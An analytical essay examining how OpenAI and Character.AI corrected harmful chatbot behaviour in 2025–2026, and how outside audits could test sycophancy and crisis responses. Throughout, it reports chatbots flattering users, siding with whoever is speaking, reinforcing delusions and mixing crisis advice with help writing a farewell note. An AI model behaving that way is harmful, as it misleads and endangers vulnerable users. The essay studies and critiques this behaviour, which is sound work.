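OpenAI restored the model only for subscribers, but a company acting out of respect for adults would extend that respect to adults who don't pay. Windows Central's *It Makes Me Uneasy* pointed out that the limit left many vulnerable users without the model. OpenAI may have had innocent reasons for it, since running an extra model for hundreds of millions of people is expensive and requiring a payment card keeps out some children. Still, OpenAI gave the choice only to paying adults, who could cancel their subscriptions.

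Altman's version of the principle also includes an exception. He wrote that treating users as adults would sometimes mean pushing back, to make sure "they are getting what they really want". A developer can use that exception to justify almost any decision. For example, it can restore a model because users want it, then remove it on the grounds that they don't *really* want it. To test whether OpenAI held the principle sincerely, we would need a case where following it was bad for business.

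OpenAI soon changed GPT-5 as well, making it warmer and having it use phrases such as "good question" and "great start" more often, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback*. The company found no increase in flattery in its internal tests. The technology blogger John Gruber had just given "Great question!" as his example of the cloying habit he most disliked in chatbots, in Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025). OpenAI and Gruber may well have been describing the same words, so whether OpenAI had kept its correction depended partly on where it drew the line between warmth and flattery.

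### October to December 2025: Code Orange and code red

After the Raine lawsuit, OpenAI restricted GPT-4o without removing it. On 2 September it announced that it would send some sensitive conversations to a different model, regardless of which model the user had picked. Later that month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the switch could happen in the middle of a chat. People paying for GPT-4o therefore lost it in the emotional conversations many of them wanted it for.

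OpenAI's rerouting of conversations was well targeted, but it annoyed paying customers. A developer worried about people in crisis would make this change because it protects them while leaving the model available to a novelist or a programmer, but so would a developer facing a wrongful-death suit. If OpenAI had started rerouting in June, before any family had sued, it would have been much harder to attribute the change to legal pressure.

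By October managers were worried that the correction had gone too far for the business. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Turley had announced a "Code Orange" to all staff. He wrote that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure ever and that the safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo listed goals, including raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

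This message to staff shows OpenAI's priorities more plainly than any public statement, because Turley was not writing it to impress outsiders. Managers had made the product safer, had seen that this made it less appealing, and regarded that as a problem to solve. If stewardship were their motive, we would expect some willingness to accept a duller chatbot. Brand protection could have led them either way that autumn, because a warmer model would help sales while a more cautious one would help OpenAI's legal position in the lawsuits.

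The memo doesn't show that managers wanted the flattery back. There are many ways to gain 5% more users, and OpenAI's main response was to let people choose a personality, such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly". In mid-October Altman wrote that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could now relax its restrictions. A company that cared about its users might also fix the danger before restoring the warmth. OpenAI also published an estimate that 0.07% of its 800 million weekly users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15%, or 1.2 million, showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The estimate describes users' messages, not the model's replies, so it doesn't contradict Altman, but it shows how many people would be affected if he was wrong.

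The second alarm came in December, when Altman issued a "code red" to push through GPT-5.2 after Google released its Gemini 3 models in November, according to ITPro. In the memo, which the *Wall Street Journal* reported, he delayed other projects, including advertising, so that staff could concentrate on improving ChatGPT. Delaying advertising meant giving up revenue, at least for a while, but the company did it to keep its lead, and nobody took it for kindness to users. The case shows that lost revenue isn't always a sign of conscience, though skeptics and defenders both tend to treat it as one.

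### The adult mode that never arrived

Altman's October announcement included a plan to let verified adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT, lifting restrictions dating from 2021. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman wants to 'treat adults like adults'*, noted that the plan came while OpenAI was under scrutiny for its chatbot's effects on users. When critics objected, Altman replied in a post that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared the plan to how society handles R-rated films (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025).

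OpenAI announced the plan before it knew how erotica would affect users' well-being, and said it would ask a new council of outside experts about this. The experts unanimously opposed the plan, and one warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*, which summarizes a *Financial Times* report. The age check also mistook about 12% of minors for adults. With 100 million underage users a week, that error rate could have let in as many as 12 million of them.

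OpenAI missed its target of launching in the first quarter of 2026 and put the project on hold indefinitely in March. It said it would wait for long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment. In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that there was still no launch date.

In this case, respecting adults' choices looked bad for business, and OpenAI dropped its planned adult mode. But there were many kinds of reasons to drop it. The Decoder reported that investors thought the risk too great for the reward and that some employees doubted the plan suited the company's mission. In the same week, OpenAI listed lawsuits over users' deaths among the top risks to its business in a document for investors, according to The Next Web (2026). According to Thubron in *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier*, OpenAI said it shelved the adult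 mode to concentrate on products for businesses, which was also why it was closing its video app, Sora.

The order of events is weak evidence against stewardship. The advisers and Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president of product policy, had already objected, but the project continued until investors also had doubts and the strategy had changed. OpenAI had similarly gone ahead despite its own testers' doubts in April 2025. The advisers may still deserve some credit for the delays, and without a dated record of who changed their mind, nobody can say which objection was decisive. How much OpenAI gave up is just as uncertain, because the product never launched and so never had customers.

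### February 2026: GPT-4o is retired

During a public question session in late October 2025, questions about GPT-4o outnumbered all others. Altman called it a model "that some users really love" and one that had harmed others in ways they didn't want, and he promised to keep it available to paying adults, at least for now. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February.

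In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) said it had restored GPT-4o because some subscribers needed time to move their work and preferred the model's warmth. It said it had since added controls for warmth and enthusiasm to newer models, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The company did not mention danger. But officials had said in internal meetings that they were scrapping the model partly because they found its potential for harm difficult to contain, according to people briefed on the decision who were quoted in a *Wall Street Journal* article republished by To Vima.

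The two explanations can both be true. A company facing 13 lawsuits over users' breakdowns and deaths, most of them allegedly involving this model, would be unlikely to volunteer that it could not make the model safe, and its lawyers would probably have removed such an admission from the draft. Without that explanation, the remaining users believed they were losing a product that had become unpopular. Some of them might have wanted to know that the company considered it hard to control.

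By then, the legal risk had grown since August from a few press reports to more than a dozen lawsuits, while the business at stake had shrunk. OpenAI kept GPT-4o when dropping it was expensive and the legal danger looked small, and dropped it when the reverse was true. A company with no concern for its users would have done the same, but so might one that cared about them and needed those six months to build a replacement they would accept, as OpenAI says it did. Jay Edelson, a lawyer for some of the families, argued that the company should have acted faster. Lawyers on his side credited their lawsuits with forcing the change.

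At least one OpenAI employee had wanted GPT-4o gone for reasons that had little to do with publicity. On 6 November 2025 a member of the technical staff who posts as Roon wrote that it was "an insufficiently aligned model" and hoped it would die soon. OpenAI was still charging for the model, so the post embarrassed the company, and Roon later deleted it. The post shows that some staff were sincerely worried, but not that the people who made the decision agreed with them.

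OpenAI's handling of the retirement also gives mixed evidence. It gave GPT-4o users 15 days' notice, whereas in May 2026 it gave 90 days' notice for o3 and 30 days' for GPT-4.5. A shorter deadline makes sense for a model the company thinks is dangerous. But OpenAI retired GPT-4.1 and o4-mini on the same day as GPT-4o, with the same short notice, and it may have become more generous after the protests. According to OpenAI, business and education customers kept GPT-4o inside their custom chatbots until 3 April. These customers were the least likely to confide in the model, but they were also among the most valuable.

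### How many people are 0.1%?

OpenAI gave a percentage without saying what it was a percentage of. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, used an estimate of 100 million daily users to get about 100,000 people. The *Journal* reported that the number could be in the hundreds of thousands. Hill and Valentino-DeVries had written that hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT each day, which would make the lower estimate too small. The middle row of the table uses an illustrative figure for "hundreds of millions", and the last row uses the 800 million weekly users OpenAI had in late 2025. The subscription figures assume that everyone paid $20 a month.

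| Users counted | People choosing GPT-4o each day | Their subscriptions over a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million a day | 100,000 | $24 million |
| 300 million a day | 300,000 | $72 million |
| 800 million a week | 800,000 | $192 million |

Only a fraction of that money was at risk, since many of these people would stay with ChatGPT after losing their favorite model. This was a small sacrifice for a company with billions of dollars in revenue, and one serious court judgment could cost as much.

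The percentage also understates demand. Free users could not choose GPT-4o, and subscribers had to find it in a submenu for every new chat. If one user in 20 was paying, 0.1% of all users was 2% of those who could choose it. Others used it weekly, or had given up on it after the automatic switching began. OpenAI had made the model harder to reach and then cited how few people used it. Companies often hide old products before withdrawing them, so this doesn't prove a plan, but the figure doesn't measure how many people would have wanted GPT-4o if it had been as easy to select as GPT-5.2.

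### Who protested, and why

Users who fought the removal gathered on X under the hashtag #Keep4o, and two researchers have studied what they wrote.

For *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) collected 1,482 English posts from 6 to 14 August 2025, the days around the first removal. Two people coded every post. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or creative projects. Some did both, and more than half fitted none of the study's categories.

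Lai then asked when disappointment turned into a claim about rights. A word-matching program scored each post from 0 to 3 by how strongly it described a loss of choice, and separately recorded any language about rights, consent or having a say. Rights language appeared in about 15% of posts that scored 0 to 2, and in 52% of those that scored 3, which used words such as "forced" or "imposed". Expressions of grief showed no such pattern.

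Lai concludes that taking away choice helped to turn private complaints into a collective protest. The association behind this conclusion rests on only 31 posts, in a sample drawn from just 381 accounts. It may also reflect how people phrase a grievance more than what caused it, since a person who writes that a company "forced" something on them is already close to talking about rights.

Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, covers far more ground, with 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model that people were mourning, to sort the 57,419 posts that were clear enough to classify. About 22,900 gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, and a post could count under two headings:

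- 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship;
- 31% cited its style and the quality of its answers;
- 29% cited users' rights or the legitimacy of the decision;
- 28% said that nothing else was an adequate replacement.

Users made a specific demand in about 27,600 posts. They asked OpenAI to explain itself and take responsibility in 46% of these posts, asked for access to the model in 42%, and objected to changes such as the automatic switching in a fifth. They sought compensation or a similar remedy in barely 1%. People were angry about how OpenAI had behaved as well as about what they had lost, which makes it hard to dismiss the movement as addiction.

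Wu's percentages are rough. So far, one person has checked the software's coding of reasons, on 200 posts, and agreed with it moderately well, but nobody has checked its coding of demands. The posts came from 6,270 accounts, which averaged almost ten posts each. Even if every account belonged to a daily GPT-4o user, they would make up about 6% of such users by the lowest estimate and under 1% by the highest. Both studies searched for a protest slogan, so neither can show what the typical user thought or how many users were relieved to see the model go.

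### The users' case against removal

The protesters argued that OpenAI had encouraged people to rely on a particular model, charged them for it, and then taken it away without asking, as if it knew better than its users what was good for them. One person in Lai's study compared the company to a tyrannical parent snatching away a child's plate. On this view, the removal was wrong in itself, even if the managers acted purely out of concern for users.

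Some said their lives were at stake. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the *Journal* that GPT-4o had talked him out of suicide one night in April, and called getting rid of it evil. Anina Lampret, a former family therapist in England, warned that the loss could itself lead to suicides. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist who spoke to Quiroz-Gutierrez, thought most healthy people would cope, but that some would feel as if they had lost a friend and a support system. If she is right, H in the inequality has to include harm that the correction causes, and managers who considered only people with delusions would overestimate the good they were doing.

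On the other side, the Human Line Project, a support group, has collected about 300 cases of delusions related to chatbots and says that most involve GPT-4o. Users' praise for a flattering model is also hard to rely on as evidence of its benefits, because flattery can itself make people feel understood, though those users may still be right. Petitions and case files therefore can't show how many people the model helped and how many it hurt, and no public study has followed a representative group of its users through the retirement.

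Even people who found the attachment baffling thought OpenAI had handled the first removal badly. Gruber thought paying customers could reasonably expect a warning, though not that old models would stay forever. In Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, Casey Newton argued that people deserve at least several months to switch models, unless there is a risk of catastrophic harm. Newton disclosed that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, which had given about two months' notice when it retired some of its Claude 3 models that summer. Despite that notice, 200 people came to a mock funeral in San Francisco.

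By Newton's standard, the second removal was better than the first but still too quick. OpenAI could have answered that the model was dangerous enough to justify the speed, but it had never told users this. In the same announcement, it repeated its commitment to "treating adults like adults".

### Character.AI and its teenage users

Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, made a much larger cut to its product. On 29 October 2025 it announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots by 25 November. It would first limit these conversations to two hours a day, then lower the limit as the date approached. Teenagers could still make videos and stories with the characters. The company also introduced age checks and promised to fund an independent nonprofit laboratory for AI safety.

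Conversation was Character.AI's main offering, so withdrawing it from younger users was closer to closing the service for them than to correcting a model's tone. Fewer than 10% of the company's roughly 20 million monthly users said they were under 18. That suggests the change directly affected fewer than two million people, although teenagers often lie about their age. Karandeep Anand, the chief executive, told TechCrunch that he expected to lose some of them. The number of users lost is a poor guide to lost revenue, because teenagers are less likely than adults to pay for a subscription, though they do see advertisements.

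The company was under intense pressure. Families had been suing it since October 2024 over harm to children, including deaths, and in September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission demanded information from it and other makers of companion chatbots. California passed a law on such chatbots in October. The day before the announcement, two US senators proposed banning AI companions for minors. Character.AI acknowledged some of this pressure, citing news reports and questions from regulators among its reasons. It apologized to its young users but insisted that the change was right.

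So the expected legal loss was large, and the decision would have made sense for a company that cared only about its survival. The company had known about the first lawsuit for a year, and would probably have acted sooner if it had been moved mainly by concern for children. But it had added protections for teenagers in the meantime and may have hoped they would be enough.

Character.AI's decision was still firmer than OpenAI's in August. Character.AI gave users a date, reduced access gradually and removed the risky activity, whereas OpenAI withdrew one model and then brought it back for paying users. Character.AI's decision was also easier to defend, because hardly anyone thinks a 14-year-old has the same right as an adult to choose a flattering companion. The company could therefore restrict teenagers without having to answer the objection that adults made to OpenAI. The only adults who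 suffered were those the age checks misclassified, who had to prove their age.

Futurism reported that Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, almost a year after the restriction. The company had been dealing with lawsuits for even longer, so the timing doesn't show that losing teenagers ruined it. Its accounts might show how much revenue it lost when they left and how much it had expected the lawsuits to cost. An outsider would need both figures to work out whether the company had sacrificed anything.

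## Testing whether the behavior and the process changed

A company's accounts can show how much it spent on a correction, but checking whether the correction worked requires talking to the chatbot. The result can also help show the developer's motive, because a developer worried about its reputation might fix different faults first than one worried about its users.

A developer protecting its brand can be expected to first remove flattery that looks absurd in a screenshot. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that when one user jokingly asked the April model whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it said the idea had potential. A developer concerned for users should also address harm that builds up over weeks of private conversation, which a reporter is unlikely to see. If it fixes the joke answers but not the long conversations, that is some evidence for the skeptics' view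 that it is protecting its brand.

Fixing visible faults first is weak evidence of brand protection, because those faults are also easier to find. An engineer can check a single reply in seconds, but checking a long conversation means playing the user for dozens of messages and then judging how the replies drifted. Even a developer that cared deeply about lonely users would probably fix the cereal café reply first.

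The prediction became weaker still in August 2025, when Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI and the company then acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. From then on, a company that cared only about its reputation also had reason to fix how its chatbot behaved in long private conversations about suicide or delusions, because those conversations could end up in court.

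A chatbot's bad advice about a boyfriend rarely leads to a lawsuit, though such conversations are as private as those about suicide. Improving this advice before any scandal is better evidence that a developer cares about users than improving responses that are more likely to bring lawsuits. Slow progress is weaker evidence that it doesn't care, since a developer that cared but had limited staff would work on responses about suicide first.

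### Designing an outside audit

An auditor could begin by writing disputes that either party might describe. Suppose Maya cancels a weekend away with her partner, Tom, to help a friend move house, and Tom doesn't speak to her for two days. The simulated user is Maya in one conversation and Tom in another, with the same facts in both. If the chatbot tells Maya that Tom is mostly to blame, and tells Tom that Maya is, the auditor can conclude that it has flattered at least one of them without deciding who was right.

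Each conversation should then run for about 20 exchanges, with a second AI model playing the user, because a fixed script can't react to what the chatbot says. In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a test of how chatbots handle teenagers' mental health, the simulated teenager answered the chatbot's actual replies. The test also split conversations at important moments, so that the teenager accepted a limit in one version and pushed back against it in another. Maya should likewise accept criticism in some conversations and protest in others.

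Tests built from real conversations are more lifelike but less flexible. *DelusionEval* (2026) used the chat logs of 18 people to test whether models encourage delusions. The people in those logs cannot respond to what a new model says, and such a small group may have had unusual problems.

The auditor also has to test the app that people use. Most researchers use the developer interface, or API, which lets a program send a model thousands of messages automatically. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, ran the same 14 scenarios through both, on subjects such as conspiracy theories and mania. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behavior in the API as in the app. In the app, it also referred people to outside help 40 times more often. With GPT-5 the gap was much smaller, and the app did worse.

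Auditors should test the effect of memory separately. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that a chatbot's memory of a user had sometimes made sycophancy worse, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect. Kirgis and colleagues used temporary chats so that one conversation wouldn't influence the next, which makes the experiment cleaner but leaves out the history a regular user has built up. On some accounts, an auditor could spend several weeks telling the chatbot about Maya's job, friends and earlier quarrels before raising the canceled weekend, then compare its responses with those from accounts that have memory turned off.

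People who rate the replies should not know which version wrote them, because anyone who expects the new model to be better may rate it higher. In the Princeton-led study by Kirgis and colleagues, research assistants pasted messages into ChatGPT and graded each answer as it arrived, so they could see which model they were grading. An auditor can remove the model names, shuffle the transcripts and give each one to two people who did not run the conversations. Those two people will still disagree. In the Kirgis study, the correlation between the two human graders' scores for individual behaviors was only 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement, although the main results held whichever grader the researchers relied on.

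Researchers should test the old and new versions in the same week. Kirgis and colleagues tested one API model twice, two months apart, and found that its behavior had completely reversed, though its name had not changed. HH was public for only a few days before OpenAI returned to GG, so researchers have mostly compared newer models with other versions of GPT-4o.

### How many conversations it takes

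Suppose a chatbot flatters users in 25% of conversations about relationships, and its developer says a new version has halved that to 12.5%. With only 20 conversations per version, chance could easily hide the improvement or create a false one. Statisticians usually ask for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, and accept a 5% risk of announcing a difference when there is none. The number of conversations needed for each version is then roughly

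n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the old and new rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. With rates of 0.25 and 0.125, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.297 ÷ 0.0156, or about 150 conversations per version.

Smaller improvements take far more conversations to detect. An auditor would need about 1,100 per version to detect a fall in flattery from 25% to 20%. Halving flattery is also harder to detect when it is rarer to begin with, so a fall from 9% to 4.5% would take about 480 conversations per version.

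The formula assumes that every conversation is independent. If the auditor writes 30 disputes and runs each five times, the runs of the same dispute will tend to give similar results. With a correlation of 0.3 between those runs, the auditor needs 2.2 times as many conversations, or 330 per version. It is better to write 150 different disputes.

Each result requires two conversations, one from each side of the dispute. Testing two versions in the API, in the app with memory on, and in the app with memory off would require 900 pairs, or 1,800 conversations. About 1,200 of these would be in the app, where Kirgis and colleagues ran 28 by hand. A volunteer could not run that many, but a university or regulator could, especially if the developer let it automate conversations in the app.

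### What tests of crisis conversations found

OpenAI's newer models handle people in crisis much better than GPT-4o did. In October 2025, psychiatrists at Stanford and Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that assesses technology for families, compared GPT-5 with the model it had replaced. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford laboratory, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave advice suited to the condition, but could not pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. OpenAI replied that it had made its safeguards more reliable in long exchanges.

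Common Sense Media (2025) reports that the partners also tested GPT-5 and three competitors on 13 conditions common among teenagers, using teen accounts with the protections switched on. All four chatbots missed "breadcrumbs", the assessment's term for clear signs of a crisis scattered across several messages. The report attributed this partly to chatbots losing track of what mattered most. So by late 2025 OpenAI had improved short exchanges more than long ones, which matches the brand-protection prediction. But competitors that had not had OpenAI's scandal had the same weakness, which suggests that the problem was not only hidden but also hard to fix.

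Kirgis and colleagues found more progress in long conversations. Over 20 exchanges in the app, GPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behavior as GPT-5. Both models referred people to help about equally often, but GPT-4o did so most around the fourth exchange and then less and less, while GPT-5 did so more as the conversation went on. This improvement came late in the conversation, a part that screenshots rarely capture. GPT-5 was still sycophantic, though, and rarely pushed back.

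*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) gives reason to doubt that newer models are safer in every way. Keeman and Keeman ran 14 scripted conversations, written by a clinical psychologist, five times on each of GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, and scored every reply from 1 to 10.

| | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Detecting a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
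| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were small enough to be chance. The newer models recognized danger more often but were also more likely to give advice best left to professionals, and both of these differences were too large to be chance. In a scenario about panic attacks, the score for avoiding unsafe advice fell from 9.68 with GPT-4o to 7.64 with GPT-5-mini.

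The largest gains came in the middle of conversations and don't show in the averages. In a scenario where a lonely retired person grows dependent on the chatbot, GPT-4o's crisis-detection score had fallen from 10 to 4 by the eighth exchange, while GPT-5-mini's had barely changed. When a 17-year-old described self-harm, GPT-4o's score fell to 3.6 early in the conversation, while GPT-5-mini's never went below 7.8.

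Keeman and Keeman conclude that users who mourned GPT-4o had not lost any empathy from the chatbot. That goes further than their evidence, because they did not measure flattery. A model can stay just as attentive to users' feelings but stop telling them they are brilliant, and some users may have missed the praise. The scores also came from an automated tool that the first author's company sells and that nobody had yet checked against human experts.

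The tests used only the API. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o behaves worse through the API than in the app, while GPT-5 behaves better, so the tests may exaggerate the improvement that ordinary users experienced.

The largest test has a similar limitation. In August 2026 Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behavior, published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 versions of models from eight or more developers. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in 2 to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69 to 82% for GPT-4o, Anthropic's Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5. Transluce could test these older models only through the API because the developers had removed them from their apps. For models still in use, it had privileged access that let it compare the apps with the API, and it found that the apps were not generally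 safer, apart from showing banners that pointed to sources of help.

Researchers in New York and London also found that GPT-5.2 was safer than GPT-4o, which often reinforced delusions, according to the OECD's *AI Chatbots Found to Reinforce Delusions and Encourage Harmful Behavior* (2026). But a psychiatrist and a psychologist who posed as patients found that the free version of GPT-5 still affirmed delusional beliefs, according to eWeek's *Experts Sound Alarm as ChatGPT-5 Reinforces Delusions, Study Finds*. Their role-play doesn't show how common this was.

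Transluce's results are weak evidence about what OpenAI learned from its own scandal. Models from Anthropic and Google had been about as bad as GPT-4o, and lawsuits, new research and better training methods affected every developer.

One remaining fault is that models increasingly put helpful and harmful material in the same answer, according to Axios' *Study* (2026). A chatbot may urge someone to seek support and then help write the farewell note. This resembles what brand protection would produce, because a hotline number looks responsible in a screenshot whatever comes after it. Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, gave Axios a more innocent explanation: models are poor at noticing distress behind a practical request. Older models were also more likely to supply the harmful material without expressing any concern.

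### What is known about ordinary advice

Everyday sycophancy has attracted fewer lawsuits and less testing. The 54 models Conlon and Schwardmann tested showed no clear trend on economic questions. The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). Researchers sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and, after removing repeat users, found about 38,000 in which someone asked what to do in their own life. An automated grader looked for excessive praise and for Claude giving way when challenged.

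Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationship conversations made up 12% of the sample and roughly 1,100 of them were sycophantic, a third of the sycophantic total. Claude often agreed that a partner was in the wrong after hearing one side, or read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness because the user hoped for it. People challenged Claude more often about relationships than about other subjects, and across all subjects its sycophancy rate doubled from 9% to 18% when people challenged it.

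Anthropic then wrote artificial conversations about relationships that imitated this pressure. During training, Claude produced two answers to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles. The next model, Opus 4.7, was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship advice.

Anthropic measured the halving in a separate stress test, so it does not show that the rate fell from 25% to 12.5%. The test used conversations that users had shared through Anthropic's feedback button and in which earlier models had been sycophantic. The new model had to continue from the sycophantic replies as if they were its own, which makes the test hard. But the choice of conversations may also favor the new model. If Opus 4.6 wrote some of the replies, it was tested on conversations selected because it had been sycophantic in them. Anthropic also changed many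 other things between the two models and says it cannot attribute the improvement to the new training material.

Even so, stewardship would lead us to expect this kind of correction. Anthropic looked for a fault in private conversations, found it in one in four relationship conversations, published the figure and tried to reduce it. Anthropic also had commercial reasons to do this, since it had advertised its restraint during the Super Bowl. An outside audit could establish whether the improvement was real, but not why Anthropic wanted it.

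OpenAI's staff found similar faults, which became public after an employee leaked an internal document to the *New York Times*. The newspaper published Kashmir Hill's article about the document on 29 November 2026. Infobae's *Uno de cada siete chats de ChatGPT pide consejos de vida* (2026) reports that about 15% of ChatGPT conversations sought life advice, and nearly half of those concerned conflicts with other people. The team responsible for the model's behavior had found that ChatGPT could inflame users' emotions and that it gave firm answers to questions nobody could answer, such as whether a partner would fall in love with the user again.

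The team also faulted ChatGPT for analyzing a situation before it had enough context. Clubic's *Près de 15% des conversations avec ChatGPT portent sur des conseils* points out that this may confirm an interpretation based on one person's account. Maya, who worries that Tom is punishing her, could become certain of it before anyone has asked why he went quiet.

On these figures, about 7% of ChatGPT's conversations are about conflicts with other people, while about 0.7% of Claude's are requests for relationship advice. The companies define their categories differently, so the true gap could be much less than tenfold. But OpenAI probably has far more of these conversations to get right, and more users to lose if it makes the conversations less pleasant.

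The leaked document is consistent with both concern for users and brand protection. OpenAI's staff had studied a harm that outsiders could hardly see, which a company concerned only with publicity had little reason to do. OpenAI then kept the findings private, which could suggest brand protection, but most companies do the same with internal research. OpenAI told the *Times* that it had worked with mental health experts on a test of how new versions answer difficult relationship questions. Results from that test before and after a change to the model would be better evidence than the document.

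OpenAI had already disclosed part of the problem two months before the leak, when it published a set of test conversations. *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the set covers difficult relationships and everyday stress as well as emergencies. More than 80 licensed psychologists and psychiatrists helped write the marking criteria. Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental* reports that just over half of the 1,215 artificial conversations involve no acute problem, and that models still had trouble asking for the right context. It also cautions that OpenAI built the test, chose one of its own models as the grader and published the results itself.

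GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o in OpenAI's own tests, but sycophancy is less prominent in the company's recent safety reporting. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with the seven most important points about the model's safety, including cyberattacks, resistance to manipulation and the monitoring of its reasoning, but none is about sycophancy. The card does report that Astra did better than its predecessor on tests of emotional reliance among users under 18. These tests use deliberately difficult cases, so the scores do not show how often the problem occurs in ordinary conversations.

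### The promises of May 2025

In its second explanation of the April failure, OpenAI promised to change how it approves models. Outsiders can confirm only some of what followed.

| Promise | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Bad behavior can block a launch, even when A/B tests look good | Not checkable | OpenAI has added blocking tests for AI agents, but no example of a launch stopped for flattery is public |
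| Volunteers will try some models in an opt-in "alpha" phase | Not checkable | OpenAI said only that it planned this "in some cases" |
| Hands-on testing will count for more | Not checkable | The weighing happens in private |
| Evaluations will improve | Kept | OpenAI now tests for sycophancy and has published mental health conversations that others can use |
| Users will hear about changes, even subtle ones, and about known limitations | Kept for major releases, not checkable for small changes | Outsiders cannot list the changes that OpenAI didn't announce |

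The promise about blocking launches matters most, because it addresses the decision that went wrong in April. OpenAI now requires its most capable models to pass alignment tests before its own staff can use them widely as coding agents. So it does hold models back over their behavior, but it introduced those tests after a security incident, and they check whether agents exceed their instructions, not whether chatbots flatter people.

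A successful block would also be hard to see from outside. If testers had stopped HH in April 2025, users would never have heard of it, so the lack of a known example doesn't show that OpenAI broke its promise. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing how many candidate models it has rejected for their personality, with dates and reasons.

OpenAI's decision to restore GPT-4o in August 2025, despite its known faults, may conflict with the purpose of this promise more than with its wording. A defender could say that this was not a launch, but a critic could answer that the promise was about not letting popularity outweigh known faults in a model's behavior.

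The leaked document shows that a team still examined ChatGPT's behavior closely in areas that automated tests had neglected. It doesn't show whether managers gave that team's judgment more weight than they had in April 2025. Checking that would require the team's verdicts on several launch candidates and the decision made on each.

OpenAI has mostly kept its promise to tell users about changes, at least large ones. It announced GPT-5 and the later adjustment to its warmth, and it dates the corrections to its Astra report, including one for a test it had set up wrongly. Replacing GPT-4o on the day it announced GPT-5 did not break the promise, which did not include advance notice. Small changes are harder to judge. Kirgis and colleagues found a reversal in an OpenAI model over two months, which shows how much a model can change under the same name.

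None of the five promises is clearly broken, partly because OpenAI worded several of them so loosely that an outsider could hardly prove a breach.

### Time spent and the habit of returning

OpenAI made further commitments in August 2025, when it told users that it did not judge ChatGPT's success by time spent or clicks. Outsiders can't check this without seeing the targets OpenAI gives its staff. The Code Orange goal of 5% more daily users doesn't break the commitment, because someone who uses ChatGPT for two minutes a day counts as much toward that goal as someone who uses it for six hours.

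For the same reason, the commitment about time spent offers less protection than it seems to. It would not have stopped managers from choosing HH for its return rate, and OpenAI has never promised to ignore return visits. Its spokesperson Hannah Wong told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company tracks return visits because they show ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". People can also come back because they have become dependent on it.

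OpenAI kept one related commitment that is easy to check. The Journal reported that ChatGPT had begun to show "gentle reminders" to take a break during long sessions, and an auditor can record when they appear. To find out whether people then stop, OpenAI could compare the length of sessions with and without the reminder.

The company has also said that ChatGPT should not encourage emotional dependence or exclusive attachment, and its spokesperson repeated this for CNN's *Her boyfriend is addicted to AI, and it's ruining their relationship*. Outsiders can partly test this, and the early evidence is mixed. Researchers at MIT found that GPT-5 handled simulated crises much better than its predecessor but still responded poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots. Helping those people might mean encouraging them to use the product less, so this is one of the few tests in which a good answer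 could cost the developer money.

An auditor could also have the simulated user say goodbye, then count how often the chatbot tries to keep the conversation going. Many chatbots end their answers by offering to do more. CNN describes a woman whose boyfriend sent her a birthday message that still included the start of a chatbot's offer to make it more romantic. Such an offer may help someone who wants a better message, so the auditor should count offers that help finish a task separately from attempts to prolong a conversation after the user has finished.

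### Promises that work without goodwill

A promise to value testers' opinions more protects users only while managers want to keep it. Opt-in trials are also weak protection, since people who volunteer for early versions may like the same flattery that HH's first users liked. Commitments that outsiders can check would restrain even a developer that cared only about its reputation, because breaking them would damage that reputation.

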